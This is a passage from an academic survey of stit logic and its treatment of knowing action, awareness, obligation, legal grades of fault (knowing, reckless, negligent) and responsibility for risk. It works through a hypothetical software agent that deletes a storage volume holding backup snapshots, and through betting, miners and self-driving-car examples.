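The same operators can express what an agent is able to do. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent a who picks one card from a face-down deck. Let φ mean that a picks the queen of diamonds. One of the available actions is to pick that card, so ◇[a]φ is true. But a doesn't know which card is the queen, so ◇K_a[a]φ is false. Duijf and colleagues call the first a causal ability and the second an epistemic one. The uninformed agent in the snapshot example has the causal ability to destroy the snapshots but not the epistemic ability.

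Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, proposed a different account of epistemic ability. They started from a puzzle in which one agent places a coin heads up or tails up and a second agent bets on which side is showing. The second agent can see the coin in one version but not in the other. An account of epistemic ability should imply that the second agent is able to see to it that the bet is correct in the first version but not in the other.

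Horty and Pacuit treated uncertainty as a relation between moments. As a result, agent a does not know which bet it is placing even when it sees the coin, and ◇K_a[a]φ is false in both versions. K_a◇[a]φ doesn't distinguish the two versions either. It is true in both, because a always knows that one of the two bets is correct.

Their solution was to add action types, which are repeatable kinds of action such as "bet heads". Betting heads when the coin shows heads and betting heads when it shows tails are different choices, or tokens, of the same type. They then defined a new operator, written here as [a]ᵏφ, which is true when the type of action that the agent a is performing would guarantee φ at every moment a cannot tell apart from the actual one. The definition requires a to have the same action types available at all those moments.

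| Formula | a sees the coin | a does not see the coin |
|---|---|---|
| ◇[a]φ | true | true |
| K_a◇[a]φ | true | true |
| ◇K_a[a]φ, uncertainty between moments | false | false |
| ◇[a]ᵏφ | true | false |
| ◇K_a[a]φ, uncertainty between pairs | true | false |

The last row gives the reply from Duijf and colleagues, who keep Broersen's formula but change the model. Two pairs are indistinguishable in the new model exactly when they were indistinguishable in the old one and agent a performs the same type of action at both. Nothing else changes, and the labels are no longer needed.

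They prove that [a]ᵏφ is true at a pair in the old model if and only if K_a[a]φ is true at that pair in the new one. This holds because we check the same histories to evaluate either formula. For the first, we take the choice with the matching label at every moment that a cannot rule out. For the second, we take the choice made at each pair with the matching label. The theorem requires that uncertainty in the old model be a relation between moments and that φ contain no knowledge operators. Without the first requirement, [a]ᵏφ still implies K_a[a]φ, but the converse can fail.

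The new models always satisfy the own-action condition and uniformity, so the type account covers no case that violates either one. Duijf and colleagues leave open whether it covers every case that satisfies both. They also object that giving two actions the same label explains little unless someone can say why the actions should share it.

*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) raises another objection. If agents always know which type of action they are performing, they can never offer the excuse that they did not know. The paper's example is a man who disarms one of two detonators without knowing which bomb it belongs to.

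Neither objection is serious for software, where the text of a command is a natural label. The agent can know that it is issuing "delete volume 7" without knowing what volume 7 holds. The label then stays the same, and the agent doesn't know which moment is actual, as with m and m′. We can treat the man with the detonators the same way if the label is "disarm the one on the left". Types are therefore convenient for building a model from recorded commands, and by the theorem we can drop them afterwards.

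### Before, during and after the choice

An agent can also know different things at different stages of a decision. Game theorists distinguish knowledge *ex ante* (before the choice), *ex interim* (once the agent has chosen but does not yet know what others chose) and *ex post* (after everyone has acted). Ramírez Abarca and Broersen define all three, as well as know-how, in stit logic. Their formulas need two more operators. Yφ means that φ was true at the previous moment, and [all]φ means that all the agents' choices together guarantee φ. The last column gives examples for the informed agent a.

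| Kind | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before | □K_a□φ | deleting the volume would lose the snapshots |
| During | K_a[a]φ | the snapshots will be lost |
| After | XK_aY[all]φ | the restore job has failed, once a sees the error |
| Know-how | □K_a◇K_a[a]φ | how to free space without losing the snapshots |

Knowledge before the choice must not depend on which choice a makes, so the formula begins with □. Knowledge during the choice is the same as knowingly doing. Under these definitions, an agent knows during the choice everything it knew before it. Assuming that agents do not forget, it also still knows afterwards everything it knew during the choice.

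An agent can also learn only afterwards that it brought something about. The uninformed a might see the restore job's error, work out what the volume held and report that it had destroyed the snapshots. The report would be accurate, but it would not show that K_a[a]s was true at m. To establish that, an investigator needs to know what a's inputs contained before it issued the command.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use a bomb squad example to show why timing matters. Luther must cut either the red or the green wire of a bomb, and the right wire depends on whether a colleague has activated a fail-safe. In one version, Luther has lost contact with his colleague, cuts the red wire as the better bet, and the bomb goes off. In the other, he is secretly working for the terrorists and has found out that the fail-safe is off. He cuts the red wire in this version too, and the bomb explodes. Luther guarantees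 the explosion in both versions but does so knowingly only in the second, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hold him morally responsible only in that one.

Their definition of know-how requires the agent to know, before choosing and whatever it then chooses, that it could knowingly see to φ. If uniformity holds, this is equivalent to the simpler ◇K_a[a]φ. The two differ in the case of uncertain permissions, where a could knowingly destroy the snapshots but, while deleting logs, does not know that it could, and so does not know how to destroy them. Broersen would reserve the term for the more demanding condition of having a plan that one knows to be effective, which usually involves several choices in a row.

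Even the uninformed a knows how to free space without losing the snapshots. Deleting old logs does this at both m and m′, and a can tell that it is deleting logs. It therefore had a safe option that it could recognise, despite its ignorance about the volume.

### Knowing what another agent will do

The own-action condition fails if a has read the scheduler's timetable and knows that a restore starts at m. It can then rule out DN, which leaves only the pair m/DR. K_a j is true, because the restore job fails there. But [a]j is false, because a's choice still contains DN, on which no restore job starts and so none fails. Agent a knows that the restore job will fail and that its own choice does not guarantee this.

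One response is to give up the condition. Duijf and colleagues doubt that the condition is desirable, since agents plausibly do sometimes know what others will do. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen do not impose it on K_a, because they want to allow for an agent that knows what a colleague is about to choose. But K_a[a]j remains false without it, so on this analysis a did not knowingly make the job fail. That verdict is too lenient, because a knew that a restore was starting and deleted the data the restore needed.

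A better repair treats the start of the job as settled. If the timetable had already fixed the scheduler's behaviour, DN, LN and WN were never open at m and do not belong in the model. The scheduler has only one choice, and a's choice D contains only DR. Now [a]j and K_a[a]j are both true, and the own-action condition holds again. The failure was not settled, because a could have deleted the logs, so a deliberatively saw to the failure.

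Agent a can know that its own choice guarantees that b sees to φ only if [a][b]φ is true. In the basic logic, that formula is equivalent to □φ, so a can knowingly guarantee what b brings about only if the outcome is settled. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen obtain the corresponding result for their next-step logic.

The repair is correct only if the timetable was binding. If the scheduler could still have skipped the job, DN was open and agent a could not rule it out from the timetable. Agent a then had a very good prediction, which may amount to practical certainty but is not knowledge in the sense of K_a. A modeller therefore has to find out how the scheduler worked as well as what agent a had read.

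### Consequences and outcomes the agent never considered

In Broersen's logic, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience. This follows from the definition of K_a, because if φ and φ → ψ are both true at every pair that a cannot rule out, so is ψ. Suppose a's inputs include a reliable configuration file, and a dozen lookups in it would show that the snapshots are the only copy of the payroll records. Let p mean that the payroll records are lost. Then p is true wherever a deletes the volume and has those inputs, so K_a[a]p is true even if a never made the lookups.

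Requiring that the outcome was not already settled does not help much, because this excludes only consequences that were going to be true anyway, and the loss of the payroll records was avoidable. K_a is therefore better understood as describing the information an agent had than the conclusions it drew. An investigator who took K_a[a]p as proof that a realised what it was doing would judge the agent too harshly.

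The second difficulty is that in Broersen's logic, ¬K_aφ implies K_a¬K_aφ, so an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. This principle, called negative introspection, holds because indistinguishability divides the pairs into groups, and every pair in a group has the same alternatives. If φ is false at any pair in a group, K_aφ is false at every pair in that group, so a knows that it does not know φ.

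Negative introspection says that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. This is reasonable for an agent that has noticed an ambiguous label and wonders whether the volume holds snapshots, but not for one to which the question never occurred. Yet the same formulas are true of both agents: neither knows that it is destroying the snapshots, and both know that they do not know. The first agent consciously takes a risk and the second acts inadvertently, which is the difference between recklessness and negligence. Dropping negative introspection would not be enough to express inadvertence, because even the agent that never considered the question would still know the tautology "the snapshots will be lost or they will not".

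Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed a remedy in the 1980s, known as awareness logic. They gave each agent, in each situation, a set of formulas that it is aware of. We can write A_aφ when φ is in a's set. The ordinary K_aφ then represents implicit knowledge, and explicit knowledge requires both K_aφ and A_aφ. If we add awareness to the stit operators, a destroys the snapshots with explicit knowledge when K_a[a]s ∧ A_a([a]s) is true. There are four possible cases:

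| Before the deletion | K_a[a]s | A_a([a]s) |
|---|---|---|
| a reads that the snapshots are on the volume and considers their loss | true | true |
| a's inputs show that the snapshots are there, but a never considers their loss | true | false |
| a sees an ambiguous label and considers that it may be destroying snapshots | false | true |
| a sees an ambiguous label and never considers the matter | false | false |

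Only the first agent has explicit knowledge. The second had all the information it needed, but the *Model Penal Code* requires awareness for acting knowingly, so this agent's case is closer to negligence. The analysis now distinguishes the third agent from the fourth, which was not possible with K_a alone.

How well this works depends on which formulas go into the set. One option is to include every formula about the topics the agent has in mind. This handles inadvertence, but an agent that has both snapshots and payroll records in mind would again explicitly know every consequence concerning the two. To avoid that, the set must include only formulas whose truth the agent can work out, perhaps within a time limit, which is another reading Fagin and Halpern allow. The logic does not determine the set on either reading, so someone judging a has to fill it in from evidence of what the program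 processed before it acted. If the program is a language model, it is disputed whether it knows or considers anything at all.

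## Obligations and grades of fault

Knowingly destroying the snapshots is a fault only if agent a had a duty to keep them. If the operator had listed them for removal, K_a[a]s would still be true, but a would not be at fault. Stit logicians have two ways to express such duties. One marks certain outcomes as breaches of a rule, and the other gives every history a value and compares a's choices by the values of the histories they allow.

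### Obligation as avoiding a violation

The first method uses a violation constant, V, a special proposition meaning "a rule has been broken". Alan Ross Anderson used such a constant in 1958 to define obligation in terms of necessity, and Paul Bartha brought it into stit logic in 1993. Broersen adapted Bartha's definition to actions that take effect one step later, so V concerns the next step, as f, s and j do. Agent a has an obligation to see to it that φ when this formula is true:

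□(¬[a]φ → [a]V)

In words, on every open history, if a's choice does not guarantee φ, it guarantees a violation. A prohibition is an obligation to see to the opposite, so for a rule against losing the snapshots we replace φ with ¬s. At m, L and W guarantee ¬s but D does not, so the rule is in force there if V is true on DR and DN.

The □ at the front makes the obligation depend only on the moment. Agent a has the same duty whether it goes on to delete or to wait, as it should if the rule is to guide that choice. The obligation is also personal, because a cannot satisfy it through someone else's action. Suppose a has a duty to see to it that no restore job fails. On DN the scheduler stays idle and no job fails, but a has still breached the duty because its choice did not rule out a failure.

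Broersen claims that obligations defined this way behave as in standard deontic logic, where an agent never has two obligations that contradict each other. The claim is true only if a has at least one choice that doesn't guarantee V. If all of its choices guarantee V, the formula is true whatever φ is, and a would have to both keep the snapshots and destroy them. If a does have a choice that doesn't guarantee V, that choice must guarantee φ, so "ought" also implies "can".

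Using a single constant for all rules causes another problem. Suppose the only rule protects the snapshots, so V is true only on DR and DN. The choices that avoid V are L and W, and both also guarantee that no restore job fails. By the definition, a is then obligated to see to ¬j, although there is no rule about restore jobs. Broersen points out that his V is not tied to any agent and suggests a separate constant for each agent or group. To judge a's deletion, we also need a separate constant for each rule, one for the snapshots and another for the job.

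### Five conditions for a breach

The definition so far takes no account of what a knows. Broersen obtains the grades of fault by changing the condition that triggers the violation while keeping the rest of the formula. A duty to see to φ then has the form □(trigger → [a]V), with one of these triggers:

| Trigger | In words | Broersen's grade |
|---|---|---|
| ¬[a]φ | a's choice does not guarantee φ | strict liability |
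| [a]¬φ | a's choice guarantees the opposite of φ | strict liability, weaker version |
| ¬K_a[a]φ | a does not know that its choice guarantees φ | recklessly |
| K_a¬[a]φ | a knows that its choice does not guarantee φ | knowingly recklessly |
| K_a[a]¬φ | a knows that its choice guarantees the opposite of φ | knowingly |

We can check which triggers fire when a deletes the volume on DR. The informed agent has read the volume's contents but can't see the scheduler's queue. The uninformed agent also can't rule out m′, where the volume holds only temporary files.

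| Trigger | Keep the snapshots, informed | Prevent job failure, informed | Keep the snapshots, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬[a]φ | yes | yes | yes |
| [a]¬φ | yes | no | yes |
| ¬K_a[a]φ (recklessly) | yes | yes | yes |
| K_a¬[a]φ (knowingly recklessly) | yes | yes | no |
| K_a[a]¬φ (knowingly) | yes | no | no |

In the first column, φ is ¬s. The informed agent knows that its choice destroys the snapshots, so all the triggers fire. In the second column, φ is ¬j. Agent a cannot tell DR from DN, but it chooses D on both, and D does not rule out a failed job, so a knows that it isn't guaranteeing ¬j. It does not know that the job will fail, and its choice does not guarantee failure. In the third column, φ is ¬s again. Deleting the volume at m′ would keep the snapshots safe, so a knows neither that it is destroying them nor that it is failing to protect them. Only the weakest of the three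 epistemic triggers fires.

The three columns differ, so the operators distinguish a known loss, a known risk and a loss that agent a had no way of knowing about. The grade "knowingly recklessly" covers an agent that knows it is leaving a bad outcome open, like the informed agent with the restore job. Broersen did not find this grade in the legal literature. He derived it from the formulas, and he takes it as a sign that the legal classification could be finer. He also observes that the distinctions between grades matter more for serious crimes than for minor ones. A police officer will not listen to someone who claims to have unknowingly walked through a red light, but the same kind of excuse is considered when somebody has died.

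An agent that deleted the volume in order to destroy the snapshots would have the same first column as one that only wanted the space. Broersen leaves out purpose because his logic has no operator for goals or intentions. He also gives negligence no trigger of its own and treats it as a kind of strict liability. He argues that the agent is liable in both cases whatever it knew, except that with negligence people can argue about what a normal person would have foreseen. This seems to leave out too much, because a negligence case is decided by whether a careful operator would have checked the volume, and no formula in the table represents that.

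### What the recklessness operator catches

Broersen ranks strict liability as the most demanding grade because it allows no excuse based on the agent's state of mind, but his formulas order the grades differently. An agent a can know only what is true, so if a's choice does not guarantee φ, a cannot know that it does. The "recklessly" trigger therefore fires whenever the first strict-liability trigger fires, and sometimes when it doesn't. In the 2009 version of the paper, Broersen notes that the reckless duty implies the strict one and considers this desirable, since an agent that has to do something knowingly has to do it.

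No harm happens in the extra cases. Suppose that the actual moment is m′ and the uninformed agent deletes the volume. Its choice destroys only temporary files and guarantees that the snapshots survive, but the agent does not know this, so the trigger fires. In Broersen's informal account, a reckless agent is liable because it took a risk that led to an unlawful outcome. The formula requires the risk but not the outcome, so it is closer to a rule against endangering the snapshots than to one against recklessly destroying them.

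The rule is also very strict, because the trigger fires whenever a does not *know* that its choice excludes the harm, and an agent can seldom know that. Suppose the disk has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at the next step, whatever a does. Then neither deleting the logs nor waiting guarantees that the snapshots survive. The trigger fires for every choice, so a breaches the duty even by doing nothing. If we require V to be avoidable, no such duty can exist. The *Model Penal Code* avoids this by requiring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but K_a cannot represent the size of a risk.

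The Code also requires the agent to disregard the risk *consciously*. K_a represents only the information an agent has, so the "recklessly" trigger fires both for an agent that wonders about the ambiguous label and for one that never considers the question. "Knowingly recklessly" has the same defect, because K_a¬[a]¬j is true of an agent that never thought about restore jobs but had enough information to show that one might fail. Adding the awareness sets described earlier to the trigger would distinguish agents that considered the risk from those that did not, provided someone has evidence of what each agent considered.

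### A rival set of formulas

In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca proposes formulas for all five grades. He includes the agent's state of mind in a description of what the agent did, whereas Broersen includes it in the duty. Suppose there is an obligation to see to it that φ, and agent a's choice guarantees ¬φ.

- **Purposely:** a knew that seeing to ¬φ was forbidden, knew that it was seeing to ¬φ, and intended to.
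- **Knowingly:** the same without the intention.
- **Recklessly:** a believed that seeing to ¬φ was forbidden and saw to some θ that was bound to bring ¬φ with it. It also believed that this connection was possible.
- **Negligently:** a again saw to such a θ, and a "reasonable agent" β would have known both the rule and the connection.
- **Strict liability:** a saw to ¬φ and could have seen to φ.

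The formula for recklessness is too narrow because it requires a to have guaranteed the harm. This excludes the restore job, although recklessness usually involves a known risk that the agent does not control. The clause about belief is also too weak. Ramírez Abarca writes it as B_a◇([a]θ → ¬φ), where B_a means "a believes that". A conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If θ is "the volume is deleted" and a believes that it could have deleted the logs instead, then a believes that [a]θ is false on some open history, which makes the conditional true there. An agent with no suspicion about the snapshots would therefore satisfy the clause.

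Introducing β is an improvement because it gives negligence its own formula, but the hard part is then deciding what β knows. If β has only the inputs that a had, it can distinguish the same situations as a and therefore knows the same things. But β, the reasonable agent, has to know more, for example because it would have listed the volume's contents before deleting it. Somebody has to decide which checks were reasonable and build their results into the model.

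### Not knowing the rule

An agent may know what it is doing without knowing that a rule forbids it. Suppose a retention policy protects the snapshots at moment m, but agent a never received the policy. Then a can't tell m from a moment n at which the same snapshots are on the volume but no policy protects them. When a deletes the volume at m, it knows that the snapshots will be lost, so K_a[a]s is true. Its choice also guarantees a violation at m, but deleting the volume at n breaks no rule, so K_a[a]V is false.

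The duties in the table above do not excuse this agent. They require only that [a]V follow from the trigger, so it makes no difference whether a knew about V. Broersen regards them as expressing the legal maxim *ignorantia juris non excusat*, "ignorance of the law is no excuse". To allow the excuse, Broersen changes the second half of the formula:

□(trigger → K_a[a]V)

Under this definition, a has the duty only if it would knowingly bring about a violation by failing to comply. With the "knowingly" trigger, the formula is false at m, because on DR the trigger K_a[a]s is true and K_a[a]V is false. So the agent that never received the policy has no duty of this kind, though it still has the ordinary one. This is a slightly odd way to represent an excuse, because a person who is excused for breaking a rule has usually broken it, while this agent is excused because it had no such duty.

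Broersen makes this change for the three epistemic triggers but rejects it for strict liability. He calls it absurd that an agent would knowingly bring about a violation by *unknowingly* failing to comply. Because of the structure of K_a, an epistemic trigger that is true in one situation is true in every situation that a can't tell apart from it, so a can know that it is true. The strict trigger ¬[a]¬s is true at m/DR and false at m′/DR′, so the uninformed agent can't know whether it is true.

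Ramírez Abarca includes the excuse in his definitions of the grades. His formulas for acting purposely and knowingly both require that a knew, before it acted and whatever it then chose, that the outcome was forbidden. The agent that never received the policy therefore satisfies neither formula. Adopting the stricter legal maxim would require dropping this condition.

### Oughts from the value of histories

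V only divides outcomes into breaches and non-breaches, so it can't represent that losing the snapshots is worse than leaving the disk full for an hour. Horty's method starts from a function that gives each history a number for how good it is. The number need not represent anyone's preferences, and it doesn't represent what agent a wants.

*Agency and obligation* (Horty 1996) proposes deriving obligations from these values by comparing whole choices, using a dominance ordering from decision theory. The simplest rule, that a ought to do whatever it does in the best histories, fails in a gambling case. Nikolai can keep his 5 roubles or stake them on a bet that leaves him with either 10 or nothing, and he has no control over which. In the best history, he gambles and wins, so it ought to be the case that he gambles. But it doesn't follow that he ought to gamble, since he can't choose to win.

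The ordering compares two choices separately for each thing that the other agents might do. Suppose the histories at m have these values:

| a's choice | b starts restore | b stays idle |
|---|---|---|
| D: delete snapshot volume | 0 | 6 |
| L: delete old logs | 5 | 10 |
| W: ask and wait | 3 | 7 |

L is better than D whether the restore starts (5 against 0) or the scheduler stays idle (10 against 6). L therefore dominates D, although L's worse outcome has a lower value than D's better outcome. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning, and it is sound here because a's choice does not influence b's. L dominates W in the same way.

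A choice is optimal if no other choice strictly dominates it. When a has finitely many choices, it ought to see to φ, written ⊙_aφ, if every optimal choice guarantees φ. In the example, L is the only optimal choice, so a ought to free the space, keep the snapshots and avoid making a restore job fail. Neither of Nikolai's two choices dominates the other, so he is obliged neither to gamble nor to refrain.

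### Oughts that depend on what the agent knows

These oughts are objective, since they depend on how good the outcomes would be and not on what agent a knows. Horty found three puzzles in which they are poor advice. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) presents the puzzles using amounts of money. As in the earlier coin example, a second agent bets on a coin it can't see, but now it can also decline to bet. Only the payoffs change from one puzzle to the next.

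| Puzzle | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €0 | €5 | to bet | neither to bet nor to refrain |
| 2 | €10 | €0 | €10 | neither to bet nor to refrain | to refrain |
| 3 | €10 | €0 | €0 | to win | to bet, but not to win |

In the second puzzle, the sensible choice is not to bet, because refraining pays €10 for certain and betting can't pay more. If the coin shows heads, betting on heads and refraining each pay €10, while betting on tails pays nothing. Betting on heads and refraining are then both optimal, so the agent has no objective obligation to refrain. The same is true if the coin shows tails, because betting on tails and refraining are then both optimal. The objective ought doesn't account for the agent's ignorance of which bet would win, which is what makes refraining sensible.

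The remedy, which Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, introduced, is to compare choices across all the moments that the agent can't tell apart. It has three steps:

1. For each choice, find its counterparts at the other moments, meaning the histories there that the agent can't distinguish from the ones in that choice. Betting on heads when the coin shows heads has betting on heads when it shows tails as its counterpart.
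2. One choice subjectively dominates another if it is at least as good at every one of these moments and the reverse is not true.
3. The agent subjectively ought to see to φ if φ is true throughout every undominated choice and all its counterparts.

In the second puzzle, a bet on heads or tails is worth €10 if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong. Refraining is worth €10 either way. It is never worse than betting and is better when the bet would be wrong, so it dominates both bets. Since refraining is the only undominated option, the agent subjectively ought not to bet.

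In the first puzzle, refraining is worth €5 either way, which is worse than a right bet and better than a wrong one. No choice dominates another, so the agent is no longer obligated to gamble. In the third, the agent knows that it objectively ought to win but doesn't know how. It has no subjective obligation to win, because neither bet wins at both moments. Although Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also count refraining as undominated in this puzzle, it is dominated under their own definition, since a bet can pay €10 and never pays less than refraining. The agent therefore subjectively ought to bet, which seems right when betting is free.

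The definition requires the own-action condition and a form of uniformity: if the agent can't tell two moments apart, every history open at one has a counterpart at the other. An agent can then always knowingly do what it subjectively ought to do, and it always knows what that is. Neither is true of objective oughts. The second and third puzzles show that neither kind of ought implies the other, though Ramírez Abarca proves that they never require opposite things. Horty's own answer uses the action types he developed with Pacuit, and its results on the puzzles are much the same. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that it requires the same types to be available at all moments the agent can't tell apart, a condition that would take infinitely many axioms to express.

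The uninformed agent's situation resembles the second puzzle. If we leave the scheduler aside, the values might be:

| a's choice | at m (snapshots on the volume) | at m′ (temporary files) |
|---|---|---|
| D: delete the volume | 0 | 10 |
| L: delete old logs | 10 | 10 |
| W: ask and wait | 5 | 5 |

L is never worse than D and is better at m, and it is better than W at both moments. So agent a subjectively ought to delete the logs, although it doesn't know that the volume holds snapshots. This explains why its ignorance is a poor excuse, because it had a safe option that it could recognise and that had no drawbacks. Broersen's "recklessly" trigger also fires for this agent, but it would still fire if deleting the volume were the only way to keep the servers running.

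However, a small change in the values can overturn this verdict. Suppose deleting the volume is slightly faster, so that D is worth 11 at m′ instead of 10. L is now worse than D at m′ and no longer dominates it. The subjective obligation to leave the volume alone disappears, even though deleting it gains only one point at m′ and could lose ten in the other situation.

The same weakness appears in Derek Parfit's miners case, which Ramírez Abarca discusses. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and they can block only one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither will probably kill one. Objectively, the rescuers ought to block the shaft where the miners are. The subjective ought avoids the worst advice, because it doesn't oblige them to block a shaft. But most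 people think the rescuers ought to block neither, and the subjective ought doesn't imply that. Blocking neither doesn't dominate, because saving nine is worse than saving all ten by blocking the right shaft. To prefer nearly certain survival for nine to a gamble on all ten, the rescuers have to weigh how likely each outcome is.

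## Risk: outcomes the agent made likely but did not ensure

The rescuers in the miners case need to know how likely each outcome is, and so does anyone judging whether agent a took an acceptable chance with the restore job. The operators so far distinguish only between what is true on every history and what is true on some, so Broersen's "recklessly" trigger fires whether the scheduler starts a restore one time in ten or one time in a million.

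The delete command fails once in a million runs, which is enough to make K_a[a]s false. A loss with probability 0.999999 and a job failure with probability 0.000001 therefore get the same description, namely that agent a neither guaranteed the outcome nor ruled it out. To tell them apart, we have to add probabilities to the models.

### A probability for what might have happened

*Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) presents a logic for judging risky choices afterwards. Most formal definitions of responsibility require the harm to have happened. But the law also punishes endangerment, such as leaving a firearm where a child can reach it, even if nobody gets hurt.

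Their models consist of states linked by actions. Once every agent has chosen an action, chance decides which of several possible states comes next. Each state has at most one predecessor, so the past is always fixed. Besides K_a and Y ("one step earlier"), the logic has two further operators, which we can write for a single agent as follows:

- [a:D]φ: φ is true after a does D, whatever the other agents do and however chance turns out.
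- Pr(φ) ≥ x: the probability of φ is at least x.

The probability operator is backward-looking because it applies to the state *after* the action. It gives the chance that the same actions would have led to a state where φ is true. In most models of chance, a probability instead belongs to an action and gives the chance of what happens next.

In the paper's main example, a health care adviser chooses a treatment for a patient whose risk of death is 60% without treatment, 55% with treatment A, 30% with B and 10% with C. Treatment A leads to a state in which the patient either lives or dies, and Pr(death) = 0.55 is true in both cases. Because the likelihood of death is still part of the state in which the patient lives, a formula about that state can express responsibility for a harm that never occurred.

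### Three tests for a risky choice

Under the usual definition, a single agent is responsible for a harm only if the harm occurred and the agent had an action it knew would prevent it. (For groups, a further condition excludes anyone whose help wasn't needed.) None of the treatments is certain to save the patient, so the adviser is not responsible for the death under this definition, even if it chose A. Gladyshev and colleagues define three alternatives. In the table, x stands for one of a's actions and r for a probability.

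| Test | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Pr(φ) > α ∧ Y∃x K_a[a:x](Pr(φ) ≤ α) | The risk is above α, and a knew an action that would have kept it at or below α |
| Safest option | ∃r(Pr(φ) ≥ r ∧ Y∃x K_a[a:x](Pr(φ) < r)) | a knew an action with a lower risk |
| Raised risk | ∃r(Pr(φ) > r ∧ Y(Pr(φ) = r ∧ ∃x K_a[a:x](Pr(φ) ≤ r))) | The risk is higher than before a acted, and a knew an action that would not have raised it |

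In each formula, ∃x comes before K_a, so a has to know of one particular action that it is safe enough.

The threshold test comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Group Responsibility for Exceeding Risk Threshold* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2023), which assumes that agents have complete information. In its example, Alice is going home from a party. Her risk of an accident is 0.01 in a taxi and 0.05 if she drives drunk, and the acceptable level is 0.02. She is responsible if she drives and gets home unharmed, but not if she takes the taxi and it crashes.

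The 2026 paper adds the example of a self-driving car to show why one test is not enough. The car's risk of an accident is 0.001 and stays the same if it keeps its speed. Speeding up raises the risk to 0.005, and stopping in a car park reduces it to 0. The table applies all three tests. For the car it uses the paper's threshold of 0.001, and for the patient it uses a threshold of 0.2, chosen here for illustration. "Yes" means that the agent is responsible for the risk.

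| Choice | Risk | Threshold | Safest option | Raised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.55 | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 0.3 | yes | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 0.1 | no | no | no |
| Car speeds up | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001 | no | yes | no |
| Car stops | 0 | no | no | no |

None of these answers depends on whether the patient died or the car crashed. Under the usual definition, the speeding car is responsible only if it has an accident. A car that kept its speed is also responsible for an accident under that definition, because stopping would have prevented it.

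Each test gives a bad answer in some cases. The safest-option test works for the patient, but it implies that a car should never be on the road. The raised-risk test works for the car, but it doesn't hold the adviser responsible for choosing A, because even A is better than no treatment. The threshold test depends on the choice of α, and a seemingly stricter threshold can clear the adviser of responsibility. If we lower the patient's threshold from 0.2 to 0.05, no treatment can meet it, so the adviser is no longer responsible for choosing A. Gladyshev and colleagues also object that endangerment offences usually don't specify a probability. They present the logic, more than any of the three definitions, as their main contribution, and expect different settings to need different tests.

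The starting level in the raised-risk test, 0.6, belongs to the state before treatment, so by the backward-looking definition it is the chance that the patient would already have been dead in that state. Gladyshev and colleagues treat it as the risk of leaving the patient untreated, which is the right comparison for a doctor but does not match the model's definition.

### The restore job

To apply the tests to j, we have to treat the scheduler as a chance mechanism. If we treated it as an agent, the two programs' actions would together determine whether the job fails. The probability of failure would then be 1 after DR and 0 after DN, so the near miss on DN would look perfectly safe.

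Suppose instead that a restore starts at m with probability 0.1. If a deletes the volume, Pr(j) = 0.1 is true afterwards whether or not the job failed. Deleting logs and waiting both give Pr(j) = 0, and a knows this. The snapshots are intact before a acts, so we can set the starting risk to 0 as well. With a threshold of 0.01, the results are:

| Probability of a restore | Threshold | Safest option | Raised risk |
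|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | responsible | responsible | responsible |
| 0.001 | not responsible | responsible | responsible |

Because a had an option with no risk, the safest-option and raised-risk tests give the same answer for any probability above zero. Gladyshev and colleagues offer a variant of the safest-option test with a tolerance for small differences in risk. With a tolerance of 0.01, a is responsible if the probability is 0.1 but not if it is 0.001. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) instead gives a degree of responsibility, subtracting the lowest available risk from the risk the agent took. This gives 0.45 for treatment A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, and 0.1 or 0.001 for a's deletion.

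Under the "recklessly" trigger, agent a is responsible for a tiny chance of disk failure that it could not reduce, but it is not responsible for that chance under any of these tests.

A stit formula describes what a is choosing on a history, whereas Gladyshev and colleagues evaluate formulas at states and name the actions. At m, their logic can express what deleting the volume would lead to, but not that a is deleting it, so the judgement has to be made one step later, using Y to refer back to m.

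The logic also requires that agent a could have kept the risk low whatever the other agents did. Suppose a file needs two halves, and agent a deletes one while agent b keeps the other. Agent a could not have guaranteed that the file survives, since b might have deleted its half, so a alone is not responsible under this logic. Gladyshev and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 framework by Mu, Najib and Oren, which they describe as closer to stit. That framework holds the other agents' actions fixed, as Sergot's test does. With b's action fixed, a could have saved the file, and this answer seems better here.

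### Probability inside the stit operator

*A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes* (Broersen, 2014) adds a probability to the stit operator. The formula [a≥c]φ means that agent a makes a choice that it believes has a chance of at least c of bringing about φ. The beliefs concern what the other agents, which can include nature, are choosing at the same moment. To calculate the chance of φ, we take each combination of the others' choices that leads to φ given a's choice, multiply the probabilities that a assigns to the choices in it, and add up the results. Agent a is always certain of its own choice.

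If agent a deletes the volume and assigns probability 0.1 to a restore starting, then [a≥0.1]j is true and [a≥0.2]j is false. Each formula has the same truth value on DR as on DN. When c = 1, [a≥c] is equivalent to the ordinary next-step stit operator, because Broersen requires agent a to assign a probability above zero to every choice open to another agent.

Because of this requirement, the logic cannot represent an agent that is wrongly certain that no restore will start. The beliefs also don't cover uncertainty about which moment is actual. If agent a can't tell whether the volume holds snapshots or temporary files, we would have to pretend that nature decides this at the instant of deletion.

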